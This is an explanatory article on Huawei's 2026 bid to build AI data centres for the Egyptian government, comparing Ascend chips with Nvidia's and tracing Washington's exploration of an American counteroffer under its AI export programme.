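# The US response to Huawei's bid to build Egypt's AI data centres (August 2026)

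## Egypt, Huawei and the market for AI chips before the bid

On 26 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei, the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment, had offered 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips in response to an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres, and that the US State Department had approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a competing offer. Huawei's offer was small, equal in computing power to a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report. But Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without a confirmed sale, and a first sale would show that foreign buyers exist and that Huawei can now supply them. It would also make Huawei a main supplier of AI technology in Africa's second-largest economy, according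 to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), an Arabic version of the same report.

### Accelerators, training and inference

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. These are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of them at once, while a laptop's general-purpose processor performs a handful. The World Bank counts several designs as AI chips, the best known being the graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs were first used for video games and made Nvidia the dominant seller. The Bank put Nvidia's share at 70 to 95 percent of all AI chips, and at 92 percent of data-centre GPUs in 2023. Huawei sells a competing family of AI chips called Ascend.

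To train a model, a developer feeds it text or images, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large model requires too much computation for one chip, so developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results constantly. The links between the chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips. A training cloud is a large group of linked accelerators that many users share as a service, so a ministry or a university can use part of it without owning any.

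Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question, transcribe a court hearing or match a face to a record. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, so an inference cluster can be far smaller than a training cloud. It is useful from its first day if it runs a model that someone else has already trained.

The plainest reason for a government not to rent all of this from a foreign cloud company is legal. Egyptian privacy rules require data to stay in the country, as W.Media's *Egypt grants data centre license to Hassan Allam* (2026) notes, so a service that works on Egyptian records needs machines in Egypt. Another reason is that a foreign provider, or the government above it, might cut off the service. Local machines keep the records under Egyptian law but offer less protection against this second risk. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China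 AI Race*, argues that whoever supplies the chips may also supply the software, the maintenance and the next generation of hardware, and that a state can end up tied to one supplier's system for years. Egypt would therefore still depend on the company that built its data centre, whether that company is Chinese or American.

### Egypt's plans up to July 2026

Egypt makes no AI chips, which in The Next Web's view leaves it to choose between the United States and China. Egypt was interested in AI before the tender. Its government set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and launched a first national strategy in 2021, mainly about skills, public services and international cooperation. The second edition, which runs to 2030, came out in January 2025, according to the International Science Council (2026).

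Large language models had appeared in the meantime, and they changed what Egypt wanted. The second edition centres on a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model, in this case for Arabic, that ministries and companies can adapt to their own uses. Such a model needs computing power, and Egypt had little. The Egyptian government's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists a high-performance computer with 68 GPUs among the achievements up to 2023. Huawei offered almost thirty times as many processors. Chips differ a great deal in power, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it explains why an order that looks trivial in Washington might matter to Egypt.

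To close the gap, the strategy plans a "cutting-edge domestic data center". Officials are to survey demand for computing, write a five-year needs report and then design a national data centre. They are also to seek partnerships with hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To buy hardware, they are to work out each year's needs, negotiate with at least two manufacturers and sign long-term contracts. The strategy names no manufacturer, and it is only an inference that the 2026 tender grew out of this plan. Still, the rule of negotiating with at least two manufacturers gave the government good reason to welcome a second offer, whichever one it preferred.

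The economic case in the same document is weaker. The government cites a white paper from the Chinese server maker Inspur and the research firm IDC, in which each extra point on an index of computing power goes with 1.8 percent more GDP. Rich countries own more computers, so this correlation cannot show what a data centre would do for Egypt.

Sources also differ on what the strategy's most quoted number measures. The Egyptian government's strategy says that by 2030 "the ICT sector can contribute to Egypt's GDP by 7.7%", where ICT means all information and communications technology. The summary in the OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) also applies the figure to ICT. But in September 2025 Amr Talaat, then communications minister, applied it to AI alone, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025). A footnote in the strategy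 explains the discrepancy. It cites the consultancy PwC, whose *AI to contribute $320 billion USD to Middle East GDP by 2030* (2018) gives 7.7 percent as a forecast of AI's contribution to the Egyptian economy in 2030.

So the OECD follows the official text, while the minister's version is closer to the number's source. The two quantities are very different. Statisticians can measure the ICT sector's share of GDP every year, but PwC estimated an effect across the whole economy, through higher productivity and extra consumer demand, which the national accounts will not show separately. The forecast also dates from February 2018, well before the AI models that prompted the second strategy. The target is best cited as one for the ICT sector, as in the document, and not relied on heavily.

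Egypt has a better argument in its location. Submarine cables between Europe, Africa and Asia cross its territory, and Middle East AI News' *Egypt to draft national data centre strategy* reports that Raafat Hindi, the communications minister in 2026, counts them as an advantage because they allow fast connections. Fast connections would help with inference for users around the region, who notice slow answers. They do much less for a training cloud, where the heavy traffic runs between chips inside the building. Despite its location, Egypt had yet to see a real rise in interest from data-centre investors, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM's report on a webinar by the research firm BMI.

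On 15 June 2026 a new arm of the Egyptian group Hassan Allam signed a licence with the telecoms regulator to build and run data centres and sell cloud services. Hassan Allam Holding's *Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure Launch* (2026) puts the company's initial investment at $400 million and names A15, a venture capital firm, as its partner. The centre is meant for government institutions as well as banks and businesses, according to CairoScene's *Hassan Allam to Launch $400 Million Data Centre Project in Egypt* (2026), and the licence was the regulator's tenth in two years. The project is private and separate from the government tender. The company listed AI among the intended uses but did not say how many accelerators it would install or who would make them, so the project cannot yet be compared with Huawei's 2,008 chips.

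The government was meanwhile drafting a strategy for data centres and cloud computing. On President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi's instructions, the ministers for electricity, communications and investment agreed to map possible sites, with the power supply and likely costs of each, and to show the map to foreign investors. Electricity supply is the main difficulty, and the electricity minister pointed to a goal of 45 percent renewable energy within two years. Hindi's political reason for the effort, which became the headline of Al-Shorouk's *وزير الاتصالات* (2026), was that data centres are a pillar of digital sovereignty.

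### Huawei's business in Egypt

Huawei had by then worked in Egypt for decades and ran its North African operations from there. *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025), the most detailed study of how Huawei does business in the region, draws on 107 interviews in Egypt and Algeria between 2021 and 2024. The interviewees included Huawei's employees and customers, government officials, and people at competitors such as Ericsson and Nokia. El Kadi had earlier worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which helped with access and may also have influenced the account. The study mainly found that Huawei adapted to each government. It offered the infrastructure and training that officials already wanted, changed course when their plans changed, and kept control of the key technology.

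Price and credit helped too. When Huawei entered Africa in the late 1990s, it bid up to 15 percent below its Western competitors. Later it could offer to handle engineering, procurement and construction while a Chinese state bank lent the customer the money, on condition that the customer spent it on Chinese contractors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University counted more than 70 loan-backed Huawei projects in Africa between 2000 and 2019. The company started in poorer countries and later moved into rich ones. The Next Web sees the same method in the Ascend offer, a small first shipment to a market that others had passed over.

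Huawei moved from networks into cloud computing. In September 2023 it promised $430 million for North Africa, including its first cloud centre there, according to Al-Monitor's *Huawei launches Egypt public cloud service as China ties grow* (2024). The Cairo centre opened on 21 May 2024, and Huawei Cloud (2024) called it the first public cloud in the region. Huawei promised to spend $300 million on it over five years and to train 10,000 local developers, and launched an Arabic language model on the same day. These pledges come from a press release, and it is unclear how much of the money Huawei has since spent. Jacqueline Shi, a Huawei Cloud executive, told the Cairo audience that the company's chips, software and training platform could help Egypt build "its data sovereignty" and its own language models. Egypt's second AI strategy, published eight months later, had much the same aims, which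 fits El Kadi's account of a company that studies what its host governments want.

At an AI data-centre summit in Egypt in April 2026, Huawei released a design guide for such centres in North Africa, covering power supply, cooling, building structure and cabling. It also promoted its SuperPoD, a large set of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one machine. One of its directors said partly prefabricated construction could bring a new data centre into service in under ten months, iAfrica reported. Benjamin Hou, the head of Huawei Egypt, linked this work to the national AI strategy, which aims to turn Egypt from a consumer of technology into a producer of AI.

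The summit also gave Huawei and the company developing the New Administrative Capital, the government city east of Cairo, a chance to court each other. Ahmed Fahmy, the company's general manager, told the meeting that the city's fibre-optic network was complete and invited technology partners to help make the city a "Living Lab" for Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). Arab Finance worked from an emailed press release, and neither report mentions a contract. But Huawei had presented its design, building method and chips to Egyptian officials about four months before the bid became public.

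### The Entity List and the American absence

Huawei struggled to supply enough chips, in large part because of American policy. Since 2019 it has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods without a licence. The list restricts what Huawei can buy but does not forbid it to sell, and a ministry in Cairo does not breach the list merely by signing a contract with the company. The American warning of May 2025 about the use of Huawei's Ascend chips is a separate measure. Restrictions on chipmaking machines have hurt Huawei more directly, holding down its output for years. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, all of them its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better one, the 910C. Bloomberg found no sign that any of those sales went through.

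American companies had better chips and far more of them, but they had not treated Egypt as a target market, despite its population of more than 100 million. The Trump administration's AI diplomacy had also given the country little priority. Both points rest on a single source, the Bloomberg report, from which The Next Web and Al-Eqtisadiah took them. There is some support from outside that report. Middle East AI News reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no major cloud presence in Egypt, so organisations that must keep their data in the country have to build their own AI tools or pay for costly on-premises systems. The same article wrongly says that the national AI strategy leaves out computing capacity, which makes it less reliable, but Huawei's claim to have opened the first public cloud in the region supports its account of the cloud market.

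American money had gone to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where data centres promised higher returns. The US had done little elsewhere in Africa, and a data centre in Kenya that the Biden administration had presented as a model of its AI diplomacy on the continent had run into trouble. The year before the bid, El Kadi advised Western governments to start from developing countries' needs for infrastructure, finance and training, and to worry less about countering China. The State Department began preparing an offer for Egypt after learning of Huawei's.

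## What Huawei offered the Egyptian government

Huawei offered a training cloud with 1,408 chips from its newest series, the Ascend 950, and two inference clusters with 600 chips in total, either from the same series or the older 910B. It planned to build the infrastructure in 12 months, compared with the ten months one of its directors had mentioned at the April summit.

Mackenzie Hawkins, who reported the bid for Bloomberg, had seen documents and spoken to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Al-Eqtisadiah attributes the chip numbers to both the documents and the people, and the 12-month plan to the documents alone. It gives no source for the intended military and surveillance uses, but Alhurra attributes them to both. The details about surveillance software come from a 102-page presentation. The account of the State Department's talks with American companies rests only on unnamed people.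 Huawei declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. At the end of August the Egyptian authorities had not confirmed that they had accepted the bid or awarded the tender, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips*.

Bloomberg's account is fairly good evidence of what Huawei proposed but much weaker evidence of what Egypt had asked for, because it describes Huawei's bid and includes little about the terms of the tender. The budget, the deadline and the names of any other bidders are unknown.

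### iFlytek and the surveillance functions

Huawei made the offer with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company. The US blacklisted both companies in 2019. They offered software that recognises vehicles and people using a national population database. They also offered a "situation awareness" platform that, according to the presentation, gives a "one screen panoramic view of the city". Such control-room products usually show camera feeds, alarms and vehicle positions on one display.

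The population database is the most consequential item in the offer. A facial recognition system searches stored records for the closest match to a face, so it can only identify people whose records it holds. With usable photographs of the whole population, cameras could identify almost anyone who walked past, rather than only people on a list of wanted suspects.

One slide shows the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, among examples of "basic video applications". Huawei and iFlytek were probably citing Chinese police systems as a reference, as sellers do. The insignia does not show that the ministry took part in the bid. The presentation also leaves unclear whether Egypt asked for a system that identifies people or the companies added one from their catalogue. If Egypt did ask for one, an American bidder would have to decide whether to supply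 it too.

There is no comparable detail on the military uses. The other public services might include schools and hospitals, since Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Huawei has been courting African governments, including Egypt's, in education and healthcare. It is also unclear which users would get which machines. The 600 chips would be the natural place to run surveillance, since matching faces and number plates is an inference task, and the training cloud would suit the Arabic foundation model in Egypt's AI strategy. These pairings are based on how the computing works, not on the accounts of the bid.

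### The Ascend 950DT

The 950 series has two versions with the same processor and different memory. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, set out their specifications a year before the bid in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He said the 950PR is for recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, in which an AI model processes the user's request. The 950DT is for training and the later stage of inference, in which the model generates its answer. The Next Web names the 950DT as the version offered to Egypt, which fits a training cloud.

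Chipmakers measure speed in PFLOPS, quadrillions of calculations per second, and the figure depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A chip calculates faster with 4 bits per number than with 8 or 16, but it rounds more coarsely. Xu says the 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits. The chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes a second from it.

The 950DT has better memory than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and handles more number formats, but it has less raw power. The Next Web nevertheless places it above the 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares chips by total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits, and finds that both 950 models score lower than the 910C. Figures in Xu's speech support this. A system of 384 910Cs delivers up to 300 PFLOPS,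 or 0.78 per chip. This must be a 16-bit figure, because the table in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* shows that the 910C supports neither of the shorter floating-point formats. Multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits gives 12.5 for the 910C and 8 for the 950DT, about a third less.

The research group Epoch AI has a plausible explanation. Each chip contains two pieces of processor silicon, and Huawei shrank each piece from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the larger pieces. Huawei now depends much more on China's SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less mature, and smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

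### How many Nvidia chips the offer equals

Bloomberg's figure of "a few hundred" top Nvidia chips fits if all of Huawei's chips are 950DTs. At 4 bits, 2,008 chips of 2 PFLOPS each make 4,016 PFLOPS. Epoch AI gives a theoretical peak of 13.5 PFLOPS at 4 bits for Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips would equal about 297 B300s.

Developers often train at 8 bits or more, however, and at 8 bits the offer comes to 2,008 PFLOPS. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, delivers 1.979 PFLOPS, so the offer equals about 1,015 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is an average of 3.9 H100s per chip, which makes Huawei's offer equal to about 260 of the chips Nvidia is making now.

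The 910B's speed has to be estimated, because Xu's speech doesn't give it. The chip has one piece of processor silicon and the 910C has two, so a reasonable estimate is half the 910C's speed, or 0.39 PFLOPS at 16 bits. The H100 does 0.989 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so 600 of the 910B chips would equal about 237 H100s. The table gives the results to the nearest ten.

| Huawei chips | Nvidia H100s | Average Nvidia chips of 2026 | Nvidia B300s |
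|---|---|---|---|
| 2,008 950DTs | 1,010 | 260 | 300 |
| 1,408 950DTs and 600 910Bs | 950 | 240 | 230 |
| 1,408 950DTs (training cloud only) | 710 | 180 | 210 |

The H100 and average-chip columns use the 950DT's 8-bit speed and the 910B's 16-bit speed. The B300 column uses the 950DT's 4-bit speed but still uses the 910B's 16-bit speed, because the 910B has no 4-bit mode. That makes the 910B look worse in that column, which is fair only for models that run at 4 bits. The figure of "a few hundred" holds in every version. The choice between 950DTs and 910Bs would matter a good deal for the inference clusters but would not change the scale of the project.

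All of these figures are peak arithmetic speeds, and three other things affect what Egypt would get: memory, the links between chips, and software.

Huawei's 950DT compares better on memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can write an answer because the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. The B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, only twice as much as the 950DT. By this measure, 2,008 950DTs would match about 1,000 B300s on paper, more than three times the number implied by their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes, however, that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, a third less than advertised, but read it at the same speed.

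The links between Huawei's chips are harder to judge because, according to Epoch AI, the company does not publish the measurements that would show how well they work. Nvidia joins 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed, and the connection beyond that group is about nine times slower. Huawei joins far more chips in one system, up to 8,192 in its planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but the speed between two chips depends on how far apart they are and how busy the network is. Huawei may well have had the SuperPoD in mind for Egypt, since each of its computing cabinets holds 64 chips and 1,408 chips would fill exactly 22 cabinets. This could be a coincidence, as 1,408 also divides evenly into servers of eight.

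Software counts against Huawei, probably by more than the links do. CANN, Huawei's set of tools for programming its chips, is years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Epoch AI writes that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, about a quarter below the 79 percent its specifications imply. The shortfall could be larger or smaller for the 950DT, which Huawei redesigned partly to make it easier to program. Customers in the case studies that Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes praised Huawei's support, though they spoke at the company's own conference and are not a random sample. An Egyptian ministry with few specialists of its own would need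 that support more than DeepSeek did.

Egypt could probably use the 1,408 chips to train a national Arabic model of respectable size, though it would be far behind the best American or Chinese systems. If the chips ran for 90 days at 30 percent of their 8-bit peak, which may be generous given DeepSeek's experience, they would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) per fragment of text, so this would be enough for a model with 30 billion parameters and about 18 trillion fragments of text. Adapting an existing open model would take much less computation. The proposed data centre is tiny by Chinese standards, although Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) calls it large. Epoch AI lists a single building, under construction in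 August 2026, that can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use the Ascend 950.

The price Huawei offered Egypt is unknown. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. At those prices, the 2,008 Huawei chips would cost about $40 million. Matching their total arithmetic speed would take 297 B300s, costing about $12 million, while matching their total memory speed would take about 1,000, costing $40 million. Huawei's chips would therefore be poor value for training and fair value for some kinds of inference, unless the company cut the price or a Chinese bank lent the money on easy terms. Either would fit how Huawei has sold telecoms networks in Africa.

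### Earlier attempts to export Ascend chips

A signed contract with Egypt would be the first confirmed Ascend export, although an earlier unpublicised sale is possible. By July 2025 Huawei had approached buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and the second-best model it offered them was the 910B. The two Gulf states had just agreed to buy well over a million chips from Nvidia and AMD over several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025), so they had little reason to want a few thousand older ones from Huawei. Potential buyers in the Emirates showed no interest, according to Investing.com's *Huawei seeks to export AI chips to Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025).

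TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B in UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes how Huawei also tried to attract customers with remote access to the CloudMatrix 384, its system of 384 910C chips, which would have stayed in China. This would have let Huawei sell the use of its best chips without shipping any. It would not have worked for Egyptian government records, because of the rule that data must stay in the country.

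In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system using Huawei chips, similar in scale to the Egyptian proposal, but distanced itself from the project when the White House objected. Huawei has also promoted the 950 series in South Korea. It was still considering sales in Latin America, according to comments by its regional cloud chief in the *South China Morning Post*.

Unlike Huawei's 2025 offers, the Egyptian bid included the company's newest chip series as well as the 910B, and it responded to a government's request for bids. Egypt also had no Nvidia order on the scale of the Gulf states' that it could rely on instead.

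### Huawei's supply by late 2026

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 vary widely. The US Commerce Department put China's total output of AI chips at 200,000, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire assumed 800,000, a deliberately high figure. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei did make 800,000, which would be more than most analysts thought. It expects output to nearly double to 1.5 million in 2026, which matches what Huawei itself expects, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

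Despite this total, the chips that Egypt would need are in short supply. Training accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to mass-produce their own. Huawei therefore used slower memory in the 950PR, which makes up half of the 1.5 million chips. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, and only about 320,000 are 950DTs. Of the 950DTs, 240,000 use Chinese memory and 80,000 use smuggled memory, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

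Even so, 2,008 chips would be about 0.6 percent of the year's 950DTs, so Huawei could fill the order. Xu had promised the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, but by June Huawei expected to have it on its own cloud service earlier, in August, according to WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026).

The faster schedule has a drawback for Egypt. Xu's 2025 plan scheduled the next chip, the Ascend 960, for the end of 2027, with twice the computing power. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version forward by three quarters, which would mean early 2027. If Huawei keeps to that date and takes the full 12 months to complete the project, Egypt's training cloud would open with chips that were a generation old. An American offer would have much the same problem, since Nvidia also replaces its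 chips quickly.

Competition for Huawei's chips in China has not eased. At the same September event, the company admitted that it could not keep up with demand. Xu has also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in *The Register*. Chinese customers would probably have bought any chips that go to Cairo, so Huawei has little need of Egypt's money. Its likelier motives are diplomacy and gaining a foothold abroad. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that its strategy in Africa and elsewhere largely follows Beijing's relations with each country.

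## Washington's approach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft

When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming an American consortium to make a rival bid. Bloomberg's sources for this asked for anonymity because the talks were confidential. Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia and AMD did not reply. Their silence is little evidence of whether they agreed to take part, since they would have kept quiet either way. The department may also have approached other companies, because Al-Eqtisadiah names these three only as examples.

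Nobody has said when or how the administration found out about the bid. Adeli writes that Washington reacted immediately, which may be right but can't be checked without a date. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, an article for governments weighing such offers, describes American engagement as increasing only after the bid became public. That account must be incomplete, because Bloomberg's first report already described the department's approach to the companies.

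A State Department spokesperson commented on the record in general terms, saying Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which the department was discussing American leadership in AI. The spokesperson said American AI "benefits the world" and the United States was ready to work with other countries "in ways that respect sovereignty and expand capabilities". In these remarks, the spokesperson did not mention Huawei, the tender or a consortium, and so neither confirmed nor denied what the unnamed people described. The department also pointed to the administration's AI export programme but would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt, according to The Next Web.

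### Whether anyone submitted a counteroffer

There is no public evidence that anyone made a competing bid. Bloomberg's headline, reproduced in AInauten's *Huawei bietet AI-Rechenzentren für Ägypten*, described the United States only as considering ("mull") a counteroffer, and Al-Eqtisadiah qualified its mention of the American offer with "if there is one". A day after the Bloomberg report, Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed a competing bid and that none of the three companies had confirmed it would take part. At the end of August it was still unclear whether Egypt had received a formal American proposal, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. On 8 September Thompson (2026) wrote only that Washington had approached companies to put together a counterbid.

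Five days later, Lee (2026) made the clearest statement to the contrary, writing in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, also for Alhurra, that "Washington responded with a rival offer". The sentence is part of a brief summary of the Bloomberg report and Xi Jinping's visit that gives no bidder, price or date. Lee then turns to the Nvidia-based Cassava project, which is private and separate from the tender. The retelling most likely turned an offer the department was exploring into one it had made. The article from theCUBE Research has the same problem. It opens by calling Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but two paragraphs later it describes the American counteroffer as outreach to three companies. Bloomberg had written, more carefully, that this was possibly the first time the two countries had competed directly for the same government AI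 tender.

No later report appears to name an American bidder or a submission date. Bids often stay secret until a government awards the contract, so a confidential American offer remains possible. But as of December 2026, the evidence indicates only that the State Department explored one.

### The American AI Exports Program

The export programme that the State Department mentioned dates from 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14320. The programme aims to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department launched it on 21 October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department selects groups of companies that can sell a complete AI system abroad, and American officials then promote these groups to foreign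 buyers.

A complete system, or "full-stack package", has five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular fields, such as healthcare, defence or government administration

Huawei and iFlytek were offering Egypt a similar bundle, ranging from chips to city surveillance software. An American chipmaker cannot match that alone, which may explain why the State Department discussed a consortium.

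The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for joining. An American company must lead each consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" such as China, or be under its control. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from manufacturing in the United States. Nvidia and AMD could find this difficult because they rely heavily on Taiwanese factories, but Commerce does not automatically reject a proposal that falls short. American owners must also control the AI models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt from this requirement if an American company adapts and supports them and they do not come from a country of concern. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models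 in a package for its own country, so an Egyptian company could in principle provide the Arabic model.

The programme has two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team with a general offer that isn't designed for a particular buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms in response to one opportunity and only has to cover the layers that the deal requires. A bid for the Egyptian tender would fit the second kind much better. But the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a web page from after the first round closed on 30 June 2026, still lists the on-demand route as "coming soon", so Commerce had no way to designate a team specifically for Egypt when the State Department approached the three companies. The government could still support a bid outside the programme, as Commerce's rules expressly allow.

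Designation brings help from American officials in meeting foreign buyers, priority in export licence reviews, and referrals to federal lenders, but it does not guarantee a licence, loan or contract. Applicants may ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance or a feasibility study, and each agency decides under its own rules. The main lender is likely to be the Export-Import Bank, the government's export-credit agency. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports plans for billions of dollars in financing from the bank, but the administration had not disclosed the amount for the first round, which countries would come first, or the interest rates and length of the loans. Without those details, Egypt's finance ministry could not have compared such an offer with a Chinese one.

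The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reported 78 applications to the US AI export program. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). At the same time, officials warned that Commerce and State had too few staff for their growing commercial work. Commerce had intended to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last applicants should have had an answer by about 20 September. It did not announce the first 33 packages until mid-November.

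By then the programme had been renamed American SI Exports, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Commerce uses the same term for advanced chips in a November export rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The software company Salesforce is in one of the 33 consortia (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Just before the announcement, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce could name Nvidia and perhaps Microsoft (cited in EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*, 2026). Applications for specific export opportunities, were to open on 30 November (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026), three months after Huawei's bid became public. These applications appear to be the on-demand route.

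The only link between this programme and the Egyptian tender is that the State Department mentioned the programme when Bloomberg asked about the tender. No source says that the consortium the department discussed ever applied, and it is unclear whether any of the 33 packages is aimed at Egypt. As of August, the programme had not produced a deal anywhere. But Egypt fits its criteria closely, because Commerce gives more weight to markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the US and from a country of concern.

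A contract in Egypt would also help answer the main criticism of the programme. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. American companies had shown little interest in Egypt before August, so if the programme helped them win a contract there, it would be hard to argue that the deal would have happened without it.

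### What each company could supply

Nobody has published the terms of an American offer, so what follows is analysis based on what the three companies sell.

Nvidia could supply the accelerators, the links between them and its CUDA software, which most AI developers already know. About 300 B300 chips would match Huawei's offer in arithmetic speed. They would fill roughly four of Nvidia's 72-chip groups and make up about 0.005 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, so Nvidia would not share Huawei's difficulty in making enough chips.

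AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, as well as the general-purpose processors that every server needs. Fewer developers know its AI software, which is a drawback for a ministry with few specialists. AMD and Nvidia would compete for the same part of the order. A consortium with both might use Nvidia's chips for training and AMD's for inference, where software matters somewhat less. Alternatively, the State Department may have wanted a second option in case Nvidia declined.

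Microsoft's role would be different and probably larger. It runs data centres, sells data tools, security software and office applications, and offers AI models through its cloud, so it could contribute to all five layers of a package. But it has no major cloud presence in Egypt. It could build one, which would take time, or provide software and support for machines owned by the Egyptian government. Based on the published details, the second option appears closer to what Huawei offered.

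The three companies would also need a server manufacturer, a builder and someone to secure the electricity. If the tender requires the recognition software that iFlytek offered, they would have to provide that too or find a partner. The Nvidia chips would bring in about $12 million, a small sum for companies of this size. Nvidia or Microsoft would give the project much attention only if they expected it to lead to larger deals or wanted to do the administration a favour.

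### The choice from Egypt's side

The technical case for the American alternative is strong. Mohamed Azzam of the International Association for Management of Technology told Alhurra that Nvidia's processors are more powerful and their software tools better established. Egypt would also be the first known foreign customer for Huawei's Ascend chips and might face problems that nobody outside China had met. Huawei could answer that it has worked in Egypt for decades and would send engineers. This matters more for inference than for training, where such help was not enough for DeepSeek.

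The common argument that Egypt doesn't need the best technology is good for AI models but poor for chips. Egypt Independent's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis, cites Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research agency, who says that for developers in poorer countries a cheap Chinese model may be more useful than a slightly better one that requires an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud. But many Chinese models are open and run on Nvidia hardware, and The Next Web notes that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, still use Nvidia hardware in China. Egypt could buy American processors and install a Chinese model on them, although an official American package could not include one.

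Azzam calls Huawei's chips the less expensive option, which is probably true per chip but not for the same computing speed. However, the *Wall Street Journal*'s estimate of Chinese state support for Huawei, which the company disputes, includes more than $30 billion in credit lines for its customers. According to theCUBE Research, analysts thought this let Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30 percent.

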